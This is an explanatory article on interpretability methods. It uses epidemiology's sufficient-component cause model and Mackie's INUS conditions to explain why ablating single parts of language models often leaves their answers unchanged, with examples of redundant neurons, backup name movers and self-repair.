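# Sufficient-component causation and the attribution of model behaviour to internal parts

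## What is a sufficient cause, and what does it mean to ablate part of a network?

Epidemiologists use the sufficient-component cause model to explain diseases with several contributing factors. According to the model, a person falls ill when some set of factors is complete, and two people can get the same disease from different sets. Ablation is an experimental method from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers ablate part of a network by overwriting that part's output while the network runs, to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

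Interpretability researchers often ablate a part that they have good reason to think is important, only to find that the network gives the same answer as before. If an answer can have several sufficient causes, as a disease can, we should expect some results of this kind. Nobody seems to have applied the epidemiological model to networks by name, although interpretability researchers do draw on closely related philosophy. The comparison needs some care, because epidemiology and interpretability use "necessary" and "sufficient" differently.

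### Causal pies

Epidemiologists used to define causes one at a time. *Causal models in epidemiology* (2006) traces the habit to Pasteur and Koch, after whose work doctors came to think that each disease had a single necessary agent. Smallpox fits that view well, since nobody gets it without the virus and it disappeared after mass vaccination, but most diseases fit it badly. Yet even in 1957, Abraham Lilienfeld proposed a definition that counts a factor as a cause if the disease becomes rarer when exposure to the factor does (quoted in Pearce and Vandenbroucke, *Educational note*, 2019). The definition doesn't mention anything else the factor might need in order to act.

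*Causes* (Rothman, 1976) defines a cause as an act, event or state of nature that starts or permits, alone or together with other causes, a sequence of events ending in the effect. A cause is sufficient if it inevitably produces the effect. Rothman observed that most causes of interest in the health field are not sufficient by themselves. They are component causes, which together make up a sufficient cause. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces disease. "Minimal" means that if any one of them is missing, the rest are not enough. For example, people think of the switch as the cause of a light going on because it is usually the last thing to change, but the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb.

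Epidemiologists draw each sufficient cause as a pie chart with one slice for each component cause. When a patient has every slice of a pie, that sufficient cause is complete and the disease begins. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, work through a deliberately simplified case, active tuberculosis. Nobody develops it without the bacterium *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, so the bacterium has a slice in every pie, and this makes it a necessary cause. It is never a whole pie, because infection can stay latent in people whose immunity holds up. The remaining slices are alcohol, overcrowding and factors that nobody has identified. In symbols, with M for the bacterium, A for alcohol, O for overcrowding and a different U for the unknown factors in each pie:

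active tuberculosis = (M and U₁) or (M and A and U₂) or (M and O and U₃) or (M and A and O and U₄)

In the example's invented figures, 70 in every 100 people who live in crowded housing and do not drink develop active tuberculosis in one population, and 40 in every 100 do in the other. Overcrowding is a slice of the same pies in both populations. Rothman and Greenland attribute such differences to the other slices. A factor has a large measured effect where many people already have the other slices of its pies and a small one where few do, so the strength of a cause depends partly on the population.

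VanderWeele and Robins noted in the *Annals of Statistics* that introductory epidemiology courses routinely include the sufficient-component cause model, although researchers had done relatively little to develop or apply it.

### Mackie's house fire

The philosopher Mackie described almost the same structure eleven years before Rothman. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), he imagines experts who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. He proposes that the short-circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for a fire. The short-circuit was not sufficient alone, because it would not have caused the fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. Neither it nor the whole set was necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an Insufficient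 but Necessary part of a condition that is itself Unnecessary but Sufficient.

Mackie's formula for all the ways a fire can start is "ABC or DEF or GHI", and so on, where A might be the short-circuit, B the flammable material and C the absence of a sprinkler. Each group of letters is one of Rothman's pies and each letter is a slice. INUS conditions closely match component causes, but a factor that fills a whole pie by itself is not strictly an INUS condition, because it is sufficient on its own. Mackie used the phrase "at least an INUS condition" to include such factors, and this broader phrase corresponds to a component cause. The correspondence also holds for a factor in every pie, such as Mackie's own example of the yellow fever virus, which plays the same role as the tuberculosis bacterium.

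Causal pies and Mackie's account of causation share the same logic, but writers on epidemiology describe the historical connection differently. Shimonovich and colleagues trace causal pies to Mackie. Pearce and Vandenbroucke say only that the two approaches align, and *Etiological Explanations* has a section on "the Mackie-Rothman model".

Mackie added two ideas that matter for experiments on networks. The first is the causal field, the background that an investigator holds fixed. Suppose someone asks why one man developed skin cancer when other men exposed to the same radiation did not. Radiation cannot be the answer, because all the men were exposed to it. The second idea concerns single events. Someone who says that the short-circuit caused this fire is usually claiming, among other things, that no separate sufficient set of conditions was present at the time. Rothman's pies have no such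 restriction, so a patient can complete two of them.

### "Why did it happen?" and "what if?"

Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, distinguishes the sufficient-cause model, which researchers use to ask why a given outcome happened, from the counterfactual model, which they use to ask what would have happened if a given factor had been absent. The counterfactual model sorts people into four types by whether they would fall ill with and without an exposure. "Causal" people fall ill only if exposed, "preventive" people only if unexposed, "immune" people in neither case and "doomed" people in both.

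Ann and Ben both drink, both have tuberculosis, and are both doomed, meaning that they would have fallen ill even if they had never drunk. They therefore belong to the same counterfactual type. Ann has completed one pie, which does not include alcohol. Ben has completed that pie and another that does include alcohol. Drinking had nothing to do with Ann's illness, but in Ben's case it was part of a complete set of causes. Suzuki calls the sufficient-cause model "finer" because several arrangements of pies can correspond to a single counterfactual type.

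An ablation is a what-if experiment. The people who run ablations usually want to know why the network answered as it did.

### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Most large language models are transformers. For each token in the text, a transformer holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which its layers update one after another. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs take their input from the stream and add their output to it, so the final stream is the sum of the token's initial numbers and all of these outputs.

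Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in one layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score for "Prize". The head and the neuron both count as parts for ablation because a researcher can intervene on either. A direction in the residual stream, which is a pattern across its numbers that may represent a concept, also counts.

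From the final sum the model computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. After "The Colosseum is in", a model that knows its landmarks gives "Rome" a high logit. Researchers often measure such behaviour by the logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one:

logit difference = logit("Rome") − logit("Paris")

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, partly because it can detect parts that work against the right answer. It also suits transformers because they add the outputs of their parts together. Apart from a rescaling step, a part that adds 1 to the score for "Rome" and nothing to the score for "Paris" adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other parts are doing. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can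 raise the probability of an answer by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting level. The logit difference can also grow because the score for "Paris" fell, even if the score for "Rome" did not rise, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate scores as well.

### Ablation, noising and denoising

A part's activation is the value it outputs on a given input. Researchers have several ways of replacing it, and the Colosseum prompt will serve for all of them:

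| Intervention | Prompt the model is running | Value put in place of the part's own |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | "The Colosseum is in" | Zero |
| Mean ablation | "The Colosseum is in" | The part's average over a dataset |
| Resampling ablation | "The Colosseum is in" | The part's value on some other input |
| Noising | "The Colosseum is in" | The part's value on "The Louvre is in" |
| Denoising | "The Louvre is in" | The part's value on "The Colosseum is in" |

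Zero has no special meaning for most parts of a network. If a part never outputs zero in normal use, setting its output to zero may put the rest of the network into a state it never otherwise reaches. Replacing the output with its average can be just as artificial. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example of Nanda's in which the activations of two neurons, plotted together, always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre, a value the pair never takes. Resampling avoids this by using a value that the part produces on some input.

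Noising is resampling with a carefully chosen second prompt. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one part's activation with the saved one. If the logit difference falls, the part carried something that distinguishes the Colosseum from the Louvre. The researcher then repeats this for the next part, often covering every layer. In denoising, the researcher copies an activation from the clean Colosseum run into the corrupted Louvre run and looks for parts that bring "Rome" back. Copying activations between runs in either direction is called patching.

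The choice of second prompt determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can reveal parts that deal with Merkel or Biden, but not parts that register a question about political leaders in general, because those parts do the same thing in both runs. Although Heimersheim and Nanda do not make the connection, whatever the two prompts have in common is part of what Mackie calls the causal field, like the radiation that all the men received.

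Interpretability researchers commonly say that noising tests whether a part is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers by human preference, labels the two procedures this way. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, with random words as the corrupted prompt, noising the head, the neuron or either word's initial representation breaks the behaviour. Of these parts, only the neuron restores the behaviour when denoised by itself. Restoring only the head's output has no effect because the information about "Peace" is still missing, whereas the neuron's clean value already reflects both words.

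None of this makes the neuron a sufficient cause in Rothman's sense. Denoising shows that a part is enough given everything the corrupted run already supplies, including the later steps that turn a logit into an answer. In Rothman's terms, the part is the last missing slice of a pie. Noising shows that a part was necessary in one run, with the other parts free to respond as they normally would. A single run cannot establish that the part is a necessary cause in Rothman's sense, which would require it to have a slice in every pie.

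### The answer that does not change

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes ablations of Ouro, a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same layers several times. When the experimenters removed the direction for a concept that the prompt asked about, 71 per cent of the answers survived. When they removed it only in the second loop, all 42 answers survived, but when they removed ten directions there, only 6 did. Removing ten directions does more damage overall, so some of the 36 losses may be unrelated to the concept. The paper gives a plausible explanation, which is that later loops can rebuild what a narrow ablation removes, so the single-direction result understates what the second loop carries.

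If patching a part leaves the output unchanged, the part may still contain the relevant information, because that information may also be elsewhere in the network. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains these methods to non-experts, gives another possible explanation as the conclusion, that the information "was encoded elsewhere". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) likewise warns that a single ablation can understate or overstate a part's role.

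Mueller explains the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle, and both rocks hit at the same moment and shatter it. If either throw is removed, the other rock still breaks the bottle. Anyone who removes the throws one at a time, and counts a throw as a cause only if removing it changes the outcome, will wrongly conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

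Philosophers call this overdetermination, and in Rothman's terms two sufficient causes are complete at once. Mackie had discussed the example of a man shot through the heart by two bullets from a firing squad at the same moment. On his analysis, neither bullet counts as the cause of death, though at least one of them had to hit. He thought this matched ordinary speech, since people hesitate over such cases, and he left open whether to adopt a rule that would count both. Epidemiologists have more reason to settle the question, because they want to find every cause of a disease. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, argue that some patients always complete more than one sufficient cause, and that this can make a true cause of disease appear not to be one.

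In Mueller's version for networks, two neurons both feed a third, and either alone can bring the third close to its maximum activation. Ablating one hardly lowers that activation, so a search that tests neurons one at a time misses both. The rocks can also arrive in sequence, with Suzy's breaking the bottle before Billy's gets there, though Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Some attention heads in language models behave rather like Billy's late rock. As of 2024, however, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model of two simultaneous causes that were each sufficient, and thought that when several parts favour the same answer, their effects more often add together, so removing one still causes a measurable drop.

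## When does removing one part change nothing?

Hall's two rocks are the smallest case of a general rule that also covers sufficient causes with several parts each, including parts they share. A researcher can use the rule to work out exactly which ablations will end a behaviour.

### The removal rule

Take a behaviour that either happens or doesn't, such as answering "Rome". Suppose that it happens whenever at least one of its sufficient causes is complete, and that a sufficient cause is complete when all of its parts are active. In logical terms the behaviour is an OR over sufficient causes, each of which is an AND over parts. An invented example with five parts will serve throughout:

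answer "Rome" = (A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E)

The prompt and the rest of the network also help produce the answer, but the formula omits them because they stay the same from one run to the next. Mackie calls such fixed background conditions the causal field.

Ablating a set of parts ends the behaviour if and only if the set contains at least one part from every completed sufficient cause. If the set contains no part of some completed sufficient cause, that cause is still complete and the behaviour still happens. If the set contains a part from each of them, none is still complete, and ablation cannot complete a new one because it only removes parts.

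Therefore, removing a single part ends the behaviour only if that part belongs to every completed sufficient cause. The part need not be a necessary cause in Rothman's sense. For example, on a prompt where C, D and E are inactive, {A, B} is the only completed sufficient cause, so removing B ends the behaviour.

It also follows that if no two of k completed sufficient causes share a part, ablating fewer than k parts leaves the behaviour unchanged. Each removed part can disable at most one of the k causes, so at least one remains complete. The converse is false. If the sufficient causes are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, removing any single part leaves one of them complete, even though every two share a part.

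The proof assumes that the researcher knows which parts an ablation removes. If B gets its input from A, ablating A may also silence B, and the rule then applies to the pair. The proof also assumes that no sufficient cause requires a part to be absent. Epidemiologists do allow such causes. In a diagram by Gatto and Campbell, one of the five sufficient causes is complete only in people without the exposure. The equivalent in a network would be a backup part that acts only when another part is gone. Removing that other part could then complete a new sufficient cause.

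### Five parts and four cut sets

On a prompt where all five parts are active, all three sufficient causes are complete. Removing any single part leaves at least one of them complete, so the behaviour doesn't change. Removing A disables two of them but leaves {D, E}. Removing B leaves {A, C} and {D, E}, and removing D leaves {A, B} and {A, C}.

To end the behaviour, a researcher has to remove D or E, and also has to disable both {A, B} and {A, C}, either by removing A or by removing B and C together. This gives four cut sets, which are minimal sets of parts whose joint removal ends the behaviour: {A, D}, {A, E}, {B, C, D} and {B, C, E}. Most small combinations fail:

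| Parts removed | Possible combinations | Combinations that end the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |

Ablating the parts one at a time would give the same result for all five as for a sixth part that did nothing. The difference appears only when the right other parts have already been ablated. With C, D and E gone, {A, B} is the only sufficient cause left, and removing either A or B ends the behaviour. Because sufficient causes are minimal, every part of one has some set of other parts whose ablation reveals its effect in this way, while an idle part has none. But the researcher would need to know the sufficient cause to choose which parts to ablate first.

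Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran an exhaustive test of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B. They found six neurons, in six different layers, that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of ablations by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's next-token probabilities don't change and grows as they move away from the original. Ablating all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while ablating six random neurons usually gave a divergence near zero.

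The experimenters then tried all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts:

| Neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", and it also fits the removal rule. If a divergence below 0.5 counts as keeping the prediction, the neurons in layers 5 and 12 are a sufficient pair, with a divergence of about 0.2 when the other four are removed. The layer 14 neuron is not quite sufficient alone, at 0.68, but it forms a sufficient pair with four of the other five neurons. At least two of these pairs do not overlap with the pair from layers 5 and 12, so removing any single neuron should leave the prediction unchanged, and it does.

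The result depends on the cut-off. At 0.7, the layer 14 neuron would be a sufficient cause by itself, and removing layers 5 and 14 together would no longer count as ending the behaviour.

The experimenters ran the subset test with all the other MLP neurons in those six layers already ablated, except four that are important on a large share of prompts. The test therefore shows redundancy within the group, but not whether other neurons in those layers add to it. By the removal rule, restoring those other neurons could not give an effect to a removal that had none.

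Other groups are much less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron apparently belongs to every completed sufficient cause within its group.

### Four runs on one prompt

For two parts, four runs are enough to tell an AND from an OR:

| Run | Both parts needed (AND) | Either part enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
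| Both present | Behaviour | Behaviour |
| First removed | No behaviour | Behaviour |
| Second removed | No behaviour | Behaviour |
| Both removed | No behaviour | No behaviour |

An ordinary ablation study includes the first three rows. The OR column has the same entry in all three, so only the last row shows that the parts do anything.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* condenses the four runs into one number, the interaction, which is the amount by which the joint effect of two removals differs from the sum of their separate effects:

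interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second

If losing the behaviour counts as an effect of 1, the interaction is the effect of removing both parts minus the effects of removing each alone. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the AND and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the OR. Epidemiologists usually get the opposite signs because they start from people with neither exposure and measure the effect of adding them.

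A patient lives through only one of the four runs. Suzuki uses the standard name for this, the fundamental problem of causal inference. Each person has an outcome with the exposure and an outcome without it, and nobody can observe both. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, describes estimating causal effects as a problem of missing values. Epidemiologists fill in the missing values using other people's outcomes. In invented figures from Rothman and Greenland, the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. Each rate corresponds to one of the four runs, but comes from a different group of people. The rates describe the effects of smoking and drinking only if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that each group would have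 had another group's rate if it had had that group's habits.

With a network, the researcher can do all four runs on the same prompt with the same weights, and so observes every outcome without having to assume that one group can stand in for another. There is also no confounding, because the researcher chooses which parts to ablate independently of the prompt.

The researcher also learns about individual cases. Poole (2010), in *How many are affected?*, concludes that epidemiologists will almost never know how many people an exposure affected, because they work with averages. Averages can also conceal interactions. Suppose that two parts form an AND on half of a set of prompts and an OR on the other half. Across the whole set, the behaviour occurs on 100% of prompts with both parts present, 50% with either one removed and none with both removed. The effects add up exactly in the average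 but not on any single prompt. According to Höfler, if the joint effect of two causes on risk exceeds the sum of their separate effects, they must act together in at least some people, but the lack of an excess does not show that they never do.

Joint ablations can distinguish between the network equivalents of Ann and Ben, the two drinkers with tuberculosis. If an experimenter could disable the sufficient cause they share, Ann would not fall ill, but Ben still would, through the sufficient cause that includes alcohol. Researchers can do this in a network if they know what to disable.

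Timing is also simpler in a network. Gatto and Campbell described a hypothetical 12-year study in which a gene deletion gives one woman liver cancer in year 4, when she would otherwise have got it in year 8. She has cancer at the end of the study either way, so the deletion's effect on her is missed, and the study finds a risk ratio of 1.7 when the full causal effect is 2.5. Poole replied that this redundancy depends on the length of the study, since the deletion does raise her risk over six years. He also denied that she could have completed two sufficient causes at different times, because she would then have developed the cancer twice. Neither difficulty arises for a language model's answer, because the model computes one set of scores for the next token at a fixed final step. But an ablation study that looks only at those scores could miss a change in an earlier layer that later layers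 compensate for, much as looking only at year 12 misses the deletion's effect on the woman.

### The same part on different prompts

Researchers usually average the effect of an ablation over many prompts, and this average depends partly on how often other parts can produce the same answer. Suppose A and B are active on every prompt, and D and E are both active on 90% of them. Ablating A then changes 10% of the answers, because {D, E} produces the answer on all the other prompts. If D and E were both active on only 10% of prompts, ablating A would change 90% of the answers, even though A itself would be the same.

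The other parts of A's own sufficient causes matter too. If A is always active, has a partner (B or C) on a share p of the prompts, and faces a complete rival {D, E} on a share q, and if these occur independently, then:

share of answers that change when A is ablated = p × (1 − q)

With a partner on half of the prompts and a rival on 10%, ablating A changes 45% of the answers. A part looks more important when its partner is present more often, and less important when its rival is. In the original example, D looks least important. It belongs to a completed sufficient cause on 90% of prompts, but ablating it never changes an answer because A and B are always present.

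Rothman and Greenland's point about the strength of a cause concerns the other causes that act together with it. Oregon State University's *Causality and Causal Thinking in Epidemiology* gives an example with a competing cause. Smoking has a far stronger association with lung cancer than radon has, but if nobody smoked, radon would look like a much stronger cause than it does now.

The formula assumes independence, which may well fail. Gatto and Campbell show how much this can matter. Suppose that every component other than the exposure is present in 40% of people. If one sufficient cause needs the exposure and component A, and a rival needs components B and C, 6.4% of exposed people complete both causes. If the rival needs A and B instead, 16% do. Parts of a network that respond to the same features of a prompt would likewise tend to be active together, which would make redundancy more common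 than if they were active independently.

A factor that never varies can go unnoticed as a cause. Rothman and Greenland describe fowl that develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds some of the birds white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Both factors are parts of the same sufficient cause, but each farmer notices the one that varies on the farm.

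*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it answers questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the logit difference between the options by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital-city questions hardly changed it, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. Like the first farmer's corn, they contributed to every answer but could not explain any difference between answers.

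### Contributions that add up to a threshold

So far a part has been either needed or not needed. In a transformer, parts often just add to a score, and the answer changes when the score crosses a line. Suppose that three parts each add 2 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", and that the rest of the network contributes −3:

| Parts active | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
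| 3 | 3 | Rome |
| 2 | 1 | Rome |
| 1 | −1 | Paris |
| 0 | −3 | Paris |

Any two of the three parts are enough to produce "Rome", so the answer has three sufficient causes, and removing one part doesn't change it. The parts contribute equally toward a threshold, so these three causes are not separate mechanisms. With twelve equal parts, any seven of which are enough, there are 792 sufficient causes.

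Removing one part lowers the logit difference by 2 and removing two parts lowers it by 4, so the interaction is zero and every part has a visible effect. If the researcher records only the answers, removing one part has no effect and removing two does, which gives an interaction of +1, the same as for an OR. A null effect on the answer and a positive interaction therefore do not show that a network has two independent ways of producing that answer.

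The 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B are a real example of additive effects. The experimenter measured the effect of removing each of the 4,096 subsets on ten questions. Adding up the effects of single removals predicted the subsets' effects almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99, and no pair of neurons interacted by more than the study's threshold. Depending on the question, the experimenter found between 15 and 306 minimal subsets whose removal had at least half the effect of removing all 12 neurons. On eight of the ten questions, some of these subsets had no neuron in common. These subsets are closer to cut sets than to sufficient causes, since they are sets to remove, and the experimenter chose the cutoff of half the effect. Still, the study shows that additive effects can produce many alternative sets.

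The six neurons that favour vowels after "an" may be another case. KL divergence compares probabilities, which cannot fall below zero. Once words like "book" have almost no chance of following "an", lowering their logits further barely changes the KL divergence. The six neurons could therefore each contribute steadily to the logits and still look redundant when measured this way. They could also be redundant in a stronger sense, with some adding little to the logits when the others are active. The subset results fit both explanations, and measuring the logits of the affected words for all 64 subsets would help to decide between them.

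### What a search through single parts misses

The removal rule explains why Mueller expects searches that remove one part at a time to miss redundant causes systematically. Such a search misses a part when another complete set of causes, one that doesn't include that part, would still produce the behaviour. The more ways a network has of producing a behaviour, the fewer of the responsible parts the search will find. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will miss those kinds in particular, so Mueller rejects the defence that missing a few parts among so many doesn't matter.

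To show that redundancy is common, Mueller points out that researchers can prune trained models, or train smaller models to imitate them, without much loss of performance. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because pruning would also be harmless if the pruned parts did nothing. The "an" neurons are more direct evidence, because removing several has a large effect even though removing one has none.

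Mueller's caveat about additive effects applies to the three contributions to "Rome" if the researcher measures the logit difference. But he adds that many methods start with continuous effects and then keep only the parts whose effects exceed some cut-off. If a hundred parts each contributed 1% of a behaviour, a 2% cut-off would exclude them all and leave no causes. Effects can also level off, as in Mueller's example of two neurons that feed a third, and then a continuous measure does not help much.

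There are too many combinations of parts to test them all. The six layers that contain the "an" neurons have 86,016 MLP neurons in total, which form about 3.7 billion pairs. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise, in which the researcher ablates the part with the largest effect, keeps it ablated and looks for the next. This should work well when effects are additive. In the five-part example, where the outcome is only yes or no, it gives no guidance at the first step because removing any single part changes nothing. A researcher who happened to remove A first would find D and E at the second step, but one who removed B first would still find nothing.

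Mueller also suggests varying the prompts and artificially activating normally inactive parts. He imagines two neurons that both make the name of a country more likely, one by detecting geographical terms and the other by detecting political terms. On a narrow set of prompts, the two may always be active together, so that removing only one changes nothing. A broader set will include prompts where only one is active, and removing it there will have an effect. Artificial activation would identify either of Hall's rocks, since each is enough alone, but it would not identify any of the five parts in the running example, since each needs another part.

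Another approach is to sample combinations of ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method for splitting a model's weights into small pieces. The method requires the output to stay the same under any combination of full or partial ablations of the pieces it counts as unimportant on a given input. If the removal rule held exactly, ablating all of those pieces at once would be a sufficient test, because removing fewer could never change the output more. But two pieces can cancel out, so that removing one changes the output even though removing both does not. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method tests some at random and uses an optimiser to look for others that change the output as much as possible. The optimiser is useful because random tests, like single ablations, can easily miss the combinations that end a behaviour when there are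 only a few, as with two of the ten pairs in the running example.

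## Do language models contain parts that stand in for one another?

At least one language model, GPT-2 small, contains parts that stand in for one another. When researchers remove three particular attention heads, the model's output still favours the right answer almost as strongly as before, partly because other heads start to do more of the same work. Interpretability researchers call it self-repair when later parts of a network make up for some of the damage from removing (ablating) earlier ones. The basic findings date from 2022 to 2024 and mostly concern small models. Stricter tests have since shown that some apparent repair involves no stand-in.

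### Name movers and their backups

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues a prompt in which Mary and John visit a store and then "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

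GPT-2 small has twelve layers with twelve heads each, numbered from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this information to steer later heads away from "John". The last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching, a form of patching in which the new value affects only chosen routes through the network. They replaced each head's output with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits only by routes that skipped all other heads. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most. Replacing those of 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, because these heads normally push down the score of the name they attend to. They called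 these two heads negative name movers, and guessed that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers by ablating all three known ones at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching in the ablated model and found other heads writing the right name to the output. They kept the eight with the largest direct effects that did not already belong to another group, and called them backup name movers.

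Of the eight heads, four behave much like the original name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues describe their cut-off for including a head as arbitrary. After the ablation, the negative name movers also opposed the right name less, and head 10.7 began to support it.

Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units. A model trained this way has to work with parts missing.

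### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They gave a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole layers one at a time by resampling.

One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers run on the changed input. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers may also depend on the missing output.

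"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" describes examples in which a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after an earlier one was removed. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

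McGrath and colleagues illustrate self-repair with a toy model. A part x normally has the same value as the input u, and a second part f adds to the output:

output = x + f, where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Suppose u is 1. In the intact model, x supplies 1 and f supplies nothing. If a researcher sets x to 0, f supplies 1 instead, so the output does not change.

It is still unclear why models learn to repair themselves, since nobody ablates their layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks parts of a network, which would reward robustness. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of head 9.9 grew as the experimenters trained a model further on indirect object identification. This suggests that training on a task can strengthen the repair of heads used for it, but it does not explain how the repair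 first arose.

### Repair without a stand-in

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text, ablating individual heads rather than whole layers. In one experiment they tested every head of Pythia-1B, an open model, on a million tokens of its training data. They defined self-repair as the part of the expected loss that does not appear:

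self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in models of several sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

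Some of this repair came from arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If s is the divisor in the intact run and s′ the divisor after the ablation, and nothing else responds:

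change in the logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and s/s′ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution leaves 9.5, which the rescaling raises by 2% to 9.69. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other part has replaced the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe the figure inconsistently, sometimes as a share of the self-repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect. They calculated it using the direct effect and treat it as a rough indication. The effect of normalisation also depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, among the tokens where it contributed most, the normalisation divisor shrank on 91% with resampling, 99% with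 mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda also studied why MLP layers suppress a logit less after an earlier part is removed, an effect McGrath and colleagues had seen. Suppose an early part adds 1 to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of the effect. In Llama-7B, the most active neuron offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, though different neurons did this on different prompts.

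Anti-erasure looks like redundancy when a researcher measures only the final answer, but it involves no second sufficient cause. In the earlier example, three parts each added 2 to the logit difference for "Rome" while the rest of the network contributed −3. If the rest of the network contributed only −1 whenever one of the three was missing, the logit difference would stay at 3, even though nothing had replaced the missing part.

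*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair is largely opposition of this kind, from "counterweights" already active in the intact model. It points out that researchers found backup name movers, the Hydra effect and anti-erasure neurons all by ablating something and seeing what changed. That procedure detects a part that stops opposing the answer as readily as one that starts supporting it.

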